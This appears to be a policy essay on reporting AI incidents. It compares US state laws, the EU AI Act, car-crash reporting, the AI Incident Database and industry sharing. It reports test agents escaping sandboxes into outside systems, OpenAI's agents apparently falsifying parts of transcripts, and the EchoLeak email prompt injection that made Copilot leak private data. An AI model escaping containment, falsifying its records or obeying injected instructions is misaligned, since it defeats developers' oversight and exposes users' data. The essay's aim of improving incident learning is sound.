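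METR now wants independent investigators to answer that question as well. According to The Decoder, it thinks they should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably address the causes. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

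A dynamic safety case would connect such findings, and the alarms that precede them, to particular claims. For OpenAI's tests, one claim might have been that agents in a sandbox cannot reach the internet. A suitable indicator would be the number of successful internet connections, with a threshold of one. The agents reached that threshold on 26 May, more than six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. An indicator for the underlying assumption, such as the number of services that separate sandboxes share, could have given a warning before the first test.

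OpenAI has tried parts of this. Its monitors can page staff at any hour, it uses its own models to keep testing the sandbox, and a model needs a new safety review at each stage. An alarm can stop the run that triggered it. In a dynamic safety case, the alarm would also suspend the claim that the sandbox is sealed, and every other test that relied on that claim would have to stop until someone showed that the sandbox was sealed again.

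## How far can others learn from confidential AI incidents?

Engineers outside OpenAI could study the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI and METR published long reports on it, which the new laws on AI incidents did not require. These laws require developers to report certain incidents to a government office, but they give other developers and researchers no right to read the reports.

### What developers must report, and who may read it

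California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. New York took its definition of a "critical safety incident" from California, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, contains the same definition. It covers four kinds of event:

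- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

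The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system has led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines for these reports.

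| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What outsiders can expect to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | An anonymised annual summary, by January 2029 |
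| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | No regular summary |

In California and Illinois, the deadline falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026), and the bill tracker BillTrack50 also lists its effective date as 1 January 2027.

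California, Illinois and New York all exempt the reports from their public records laws. Officials in Illinois may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list other developers or universities. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, has a similar list. In both states, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report. New York's office may consider these risks but does not have to, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide for insurers.

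The EU's AI Act requires the officials who receive a report to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A researcher could request the report under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests.

Even someone with access to a state's files might not learn much from them, because a report could meet the state's requirements and still be no more useful than "Alarm failed, alarm replaced". In Illinois, a developer only has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, add "a short and plain statement" of what happened and indicate whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more but does not have to, and it never has to state a cause. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the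 RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The European code requires more. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft already committed developers to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The AI Office will therefore probably receive the reports that other engineers could learn the most from, but there is no plan to share even a summary with them.

### Would the break-ins of 2026 have counted?

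Most of the summer's incidents would probably fall outside the definition the three states share. Nobody is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face or when Claude models got into real companies' systems, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

Only the category of deception comes close to covering these incidents. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. This might count as deceiving the developer, but OpenAI would also have to conclude that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's models did not need to deceive anyone to reach the internet, because somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

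The definition also leaves out the theft of a model's weights unless somebody has been hurt, and the thief may have had the model for a year before that happens. The European code is better here because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. It might also cover the break-ins.

### What did the delays cost?

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one in April. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Google's case dated from May, but the company confirmed it only in September, at least three months later and after a press report.

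These two delays may have had different causes. Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and published its findings about a week later, so for nearly all of the three months nobody at the company seems to have recognised what had happened. A 72-hour reporting deadline like the one in Illinois would not have helped, because it starts only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If Google knew about its case in May, a duty to report could have made a real difference, provided that the law covered the incident and the report was shared outside government.

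Earlier sharing might have prevented some of these incidents, but there is no direct evidence that it would have. If Anthropic had noticed its first case in April and warned Google at once, Google would have had a reason to check its own tests before its model got out in May. The warning would have helped only if Google's tests had a similar fault and the right people had acted within weeks. The best evidence for sharing is that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents and find them. This shows that sharing can uncover old incidents, but not that it prevents new ones.

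All of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by one outside partner. A testing company that works for several developers might be the first to notice that they share a problem. It could warn them within a day, without involving a regulator, if its contracts allowed.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose four other developers have the same fault in their tests, and each has a 2 per cent chance per week of an incident because of it (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them has an incident before the warning arrives depends on how long they wait:

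| Time until the others hear | Chance of at least one more incident |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% |
| 15 days | 16% |
| 12 weeks | 62% |
| 1 year | 99% |

The difference between New York's deadline and California's seems to matter to other developers only if the official who receives the report warns them. Otherwise they may have to wait for the annual summary, and by then the fault will probably have caused another incident.

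The owner of the affected system may also learn of an incident late. In June, an AI model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government received no report until September. For at least two months, the people who could have checked the portal's logs, closed the gap and warned patients if necessary had no reason to do so. An earlier report would have let them start sooner, though we can again only infer whether it would have prevented any harm. The American state laws would have informed them indirectly at best. The Illinois reporting rules do not require a developer whose model has entered someone else's system to tell the owner, although other laws may. Nor do the Illinois rules include foreign governments among those to whom officials may forward a report.

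### Redacted crash reports

Automated driving has the longest record of compulsory incident reporting for AI. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under its Standing General Order, to report certain crashes in which a self-driving or advanced driver assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five.

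NHTSA publishes the data, so anyone can see which company was involved, where the crash happened, how fast the car was going and how badly people were hurt. But a company may claim that three items are confidential business information:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for
- the written account of the crash

These are the items a hazard analyst would most want. For example, a car might brake hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it because its software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a wall, and the car behind might run into it. Without the three items, the record describes only a rear-end collision at night on a dry road, and an engineer at another company would probably blame the driver behind.

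In the data published up to 2025, Tesla almost always withheld the written account, while Waymo usually let NHTSA publish it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has also for years published collision reports from companies testing self-driving cars, with a description of each crash, and companies have continued to test there. It therefore seems unlikely that publishing an account of a crash always does serious commercial damage.

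The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi service in San Francisco involved a more serious omission, because the regulator did not get the full account either. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its programmed response and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

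Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The next day, staff tried to show California officials a video of it, but they had trouble with the internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise later hired a law firm to investigate, which found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before that meeting. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid a further $500,000 fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

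The missing sentence contained the lesson for other developers that a car should not move after a collision until it has established that nobody is underneath. A hazard analyst might have learned little from the first impact, which was largely the human driver's fault. But she would add the dragging to her worksheet as a new row, with a cause, a consequence and an obvious safeguard.

Other companies did get this lesson fairly soon, because US law requires manufacturers to explain safety recalls publicly. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It described the fault and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Analysts at other companies therefore had a scenario and a rough frequency within about five weeks of the crash. AI developers outside the car industry have no comparable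 duty to explain a fault publicly when they correct a model.

### The AI Incident Database

Engineers who can't read official reports can use public collections. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor (2020) introduced in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*. It groups press articles and other public documents by incident. Its third entry, on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports when McGregor wrote. By 2024 the database had more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

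Public reports can be enough to reveal a hazard. McGregor gives the example of a company about to add automatic translation to a social network. A search of the database finds a report of a man who was arrested because software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". The company could add this scenario to its hazard log, rate the consequence as severe, and list a safeguard, such as a label on every machine translation. It would not know why the software made the mistake, but it might not need to know that in this case.

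More often, which correction will work depends on the cause. Paeth and colleagues found several entries about the same model of self-driving car with no technical details to tell them apart, although one car may have braked for no reason and another may have misread a stop sign. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot that insulted minorities. The database lists the cause as "distributional bias" (roughly, unrepresentative data), but readers cannot tell from the public record whether, for instance, the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers were at fault.

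Outsiders can lack important information about a problem even after the company has acknowledged it. Researchers discovered a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, and public notices described what had happened. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised it as foreign and obeyed anyway. A better filter might be enough in the first case, but the second would suggest that the model needs different training. Without the logs and details of the fix, outsiders also cannot judge how much risk remains.

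The database is also a poor basis for estimating how often incidents happen. McGregor treats the number of articles about an incident as a rough measure of public interest, and an incident that interests no journalist may never appear in the database. Paeth and colleagues add that popular AI systems can fail thousands of people in much the same way. The editors have proposed recording such repetitions as "variants" of a known incident, but that would still not establish how many times each one has happened.

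### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest developers also have a private channel. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the agreement covered all four companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026.

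This arrangement resembles INPO's exchange among American nuclear operators. A member can describe a weakness in detail without telling the public or potential attackers, and a warning could reach the other members long before any official summary. It also has much the same drawback, because a small company, university or developer outside the Forum receives none of this information, though it may run the same kind of test with fewer people to check it.

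Outsiders can hardly judge how well the channel works, because the Forum does not publish what members tell each other. The events of July are only weak evidence. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that no earlier private warning had prompted one. But OpenAI had realised only the day before that its own agents were responsible, so it could not have privately warned others about the attack much sooner. It could have shared the earlier signs, such as the agents' first successful connection to the internet on 26 May, but a company is unlikely to warn others about signs whose importance it hasn't understood.

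### Gaps in AI incident reporting

Sidhu and colleagues compared existing definitions, databases and reporting rules, and found that they differ at almost every step. Some definitions include near misses, while the EU's definition requires actual harm. No system for reporting AI near misses is widely used. In the solvent tank example, most AI reporting rules would cover the fire but not the silent alarm.

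Detection is another weakness. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. They also read the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only about half mentioned a dedicated process for responding to incidents. The companies may do more internally than they publish, but other developers can't learn from unpublished procedures.

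It is also unclear what to count as one incident. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. If they count as a single incident because they came from the same kind of mistake, the rate falls to one in 141,000. Neither rate is ideal for another developer, who would want to know how many of the transcripts came from tests with an open internet connection, where the risk was concentrated. Still, Anthropic gave outsiders the number of both incidents and transcripts, which is more than they can get from the AI Incident Database or, probably, from the states' summaries.

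Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that would fix some of these problems. A developer would file a first report quickly, with each date and estimate marked as known, estimated or unknown, and add the causes in later reports under the same number. The template also has fields for the model's version, the tools it could use, existing safeguards and suspected causes. An analyst could fill in most of a HAZOP row from such a report.

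The template has no field for whether the developer's own risk assessment had included the scenario. Such a field would add little work for the developer, and with enough answers, researchers could begin to estimate the coverage of AI companies' threat models.

Investigators also need the logs to still exist when someone notices the incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for the company to store nothing. If an incident like those of April had happened in ordinary use and gone unnoticed for three months, the transcript might have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer where an agent can do more damage, for example when it has access to a user's bank account. Longer storage increases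 the risk to users' privacy, so it makes sense to limit it to such cases.

### Confidential or public reports?

Some reasons for confidentiality are the same as in other industries. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers, and transcripts may contain users' private data or a company's training methods. With AI, published transcripts could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn which behaviour a monitor had missed.

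The argument that people report more freely in confidence needs some adjustment for AI. Aviation depends on pilots admitting to mistakes that nobody else saw, whereas an AI agent's actions are usually logged whether or not anybody confesses. People still matter, since they caught more than a third of the incidents in the study of cloud services. A company must also be willing to search its logs. Anthropic greatly widened its search after its first findings, but a company that had to publish every embarrassing result might prefer to search less, particularly where the legal deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company learns of it.

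Anonymity works less well in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. If a state summary describes an incident in enough detail to be useful, people in the industry will probably guess whose model it was. An official who wants to prevent this has to cut those details, and in a year with two or three incidents there may be almost nothing left. The Illinois law also limits the detail by forbidding the summary to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

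Ezell and colleagues argue that if incident reports stay inside the company, outsiders can't check its analysis or hold it to account. Anthropic's later correction of its first explanation partly supports this argument. Anthropic found the mistake itself, but a less careful company might have left the mistaken explanation in its files, as Shell apparently did after the runaway at Nanhai.

Both sides' arguments are compatible with handling parts of the record differently. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete ones for investigators. If a test is found to have an open internet connection, other developers need a private warning within days. A public account of the cause and the correction can follow once they have had time to check their own tests. The full transcripts can stay with the developer that ran the test and an outside investigator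 such as METR.

The Illinois law contains a rule that would make such public accounts more useful. When a developer redacts a safety document it has to publish, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The rule does not cover incident reports, which the state keeps from the public. If the rule covered them, an engineer who read that a developer had removed "the name of the shared software service" would know that a shared service was involved and could check her own.
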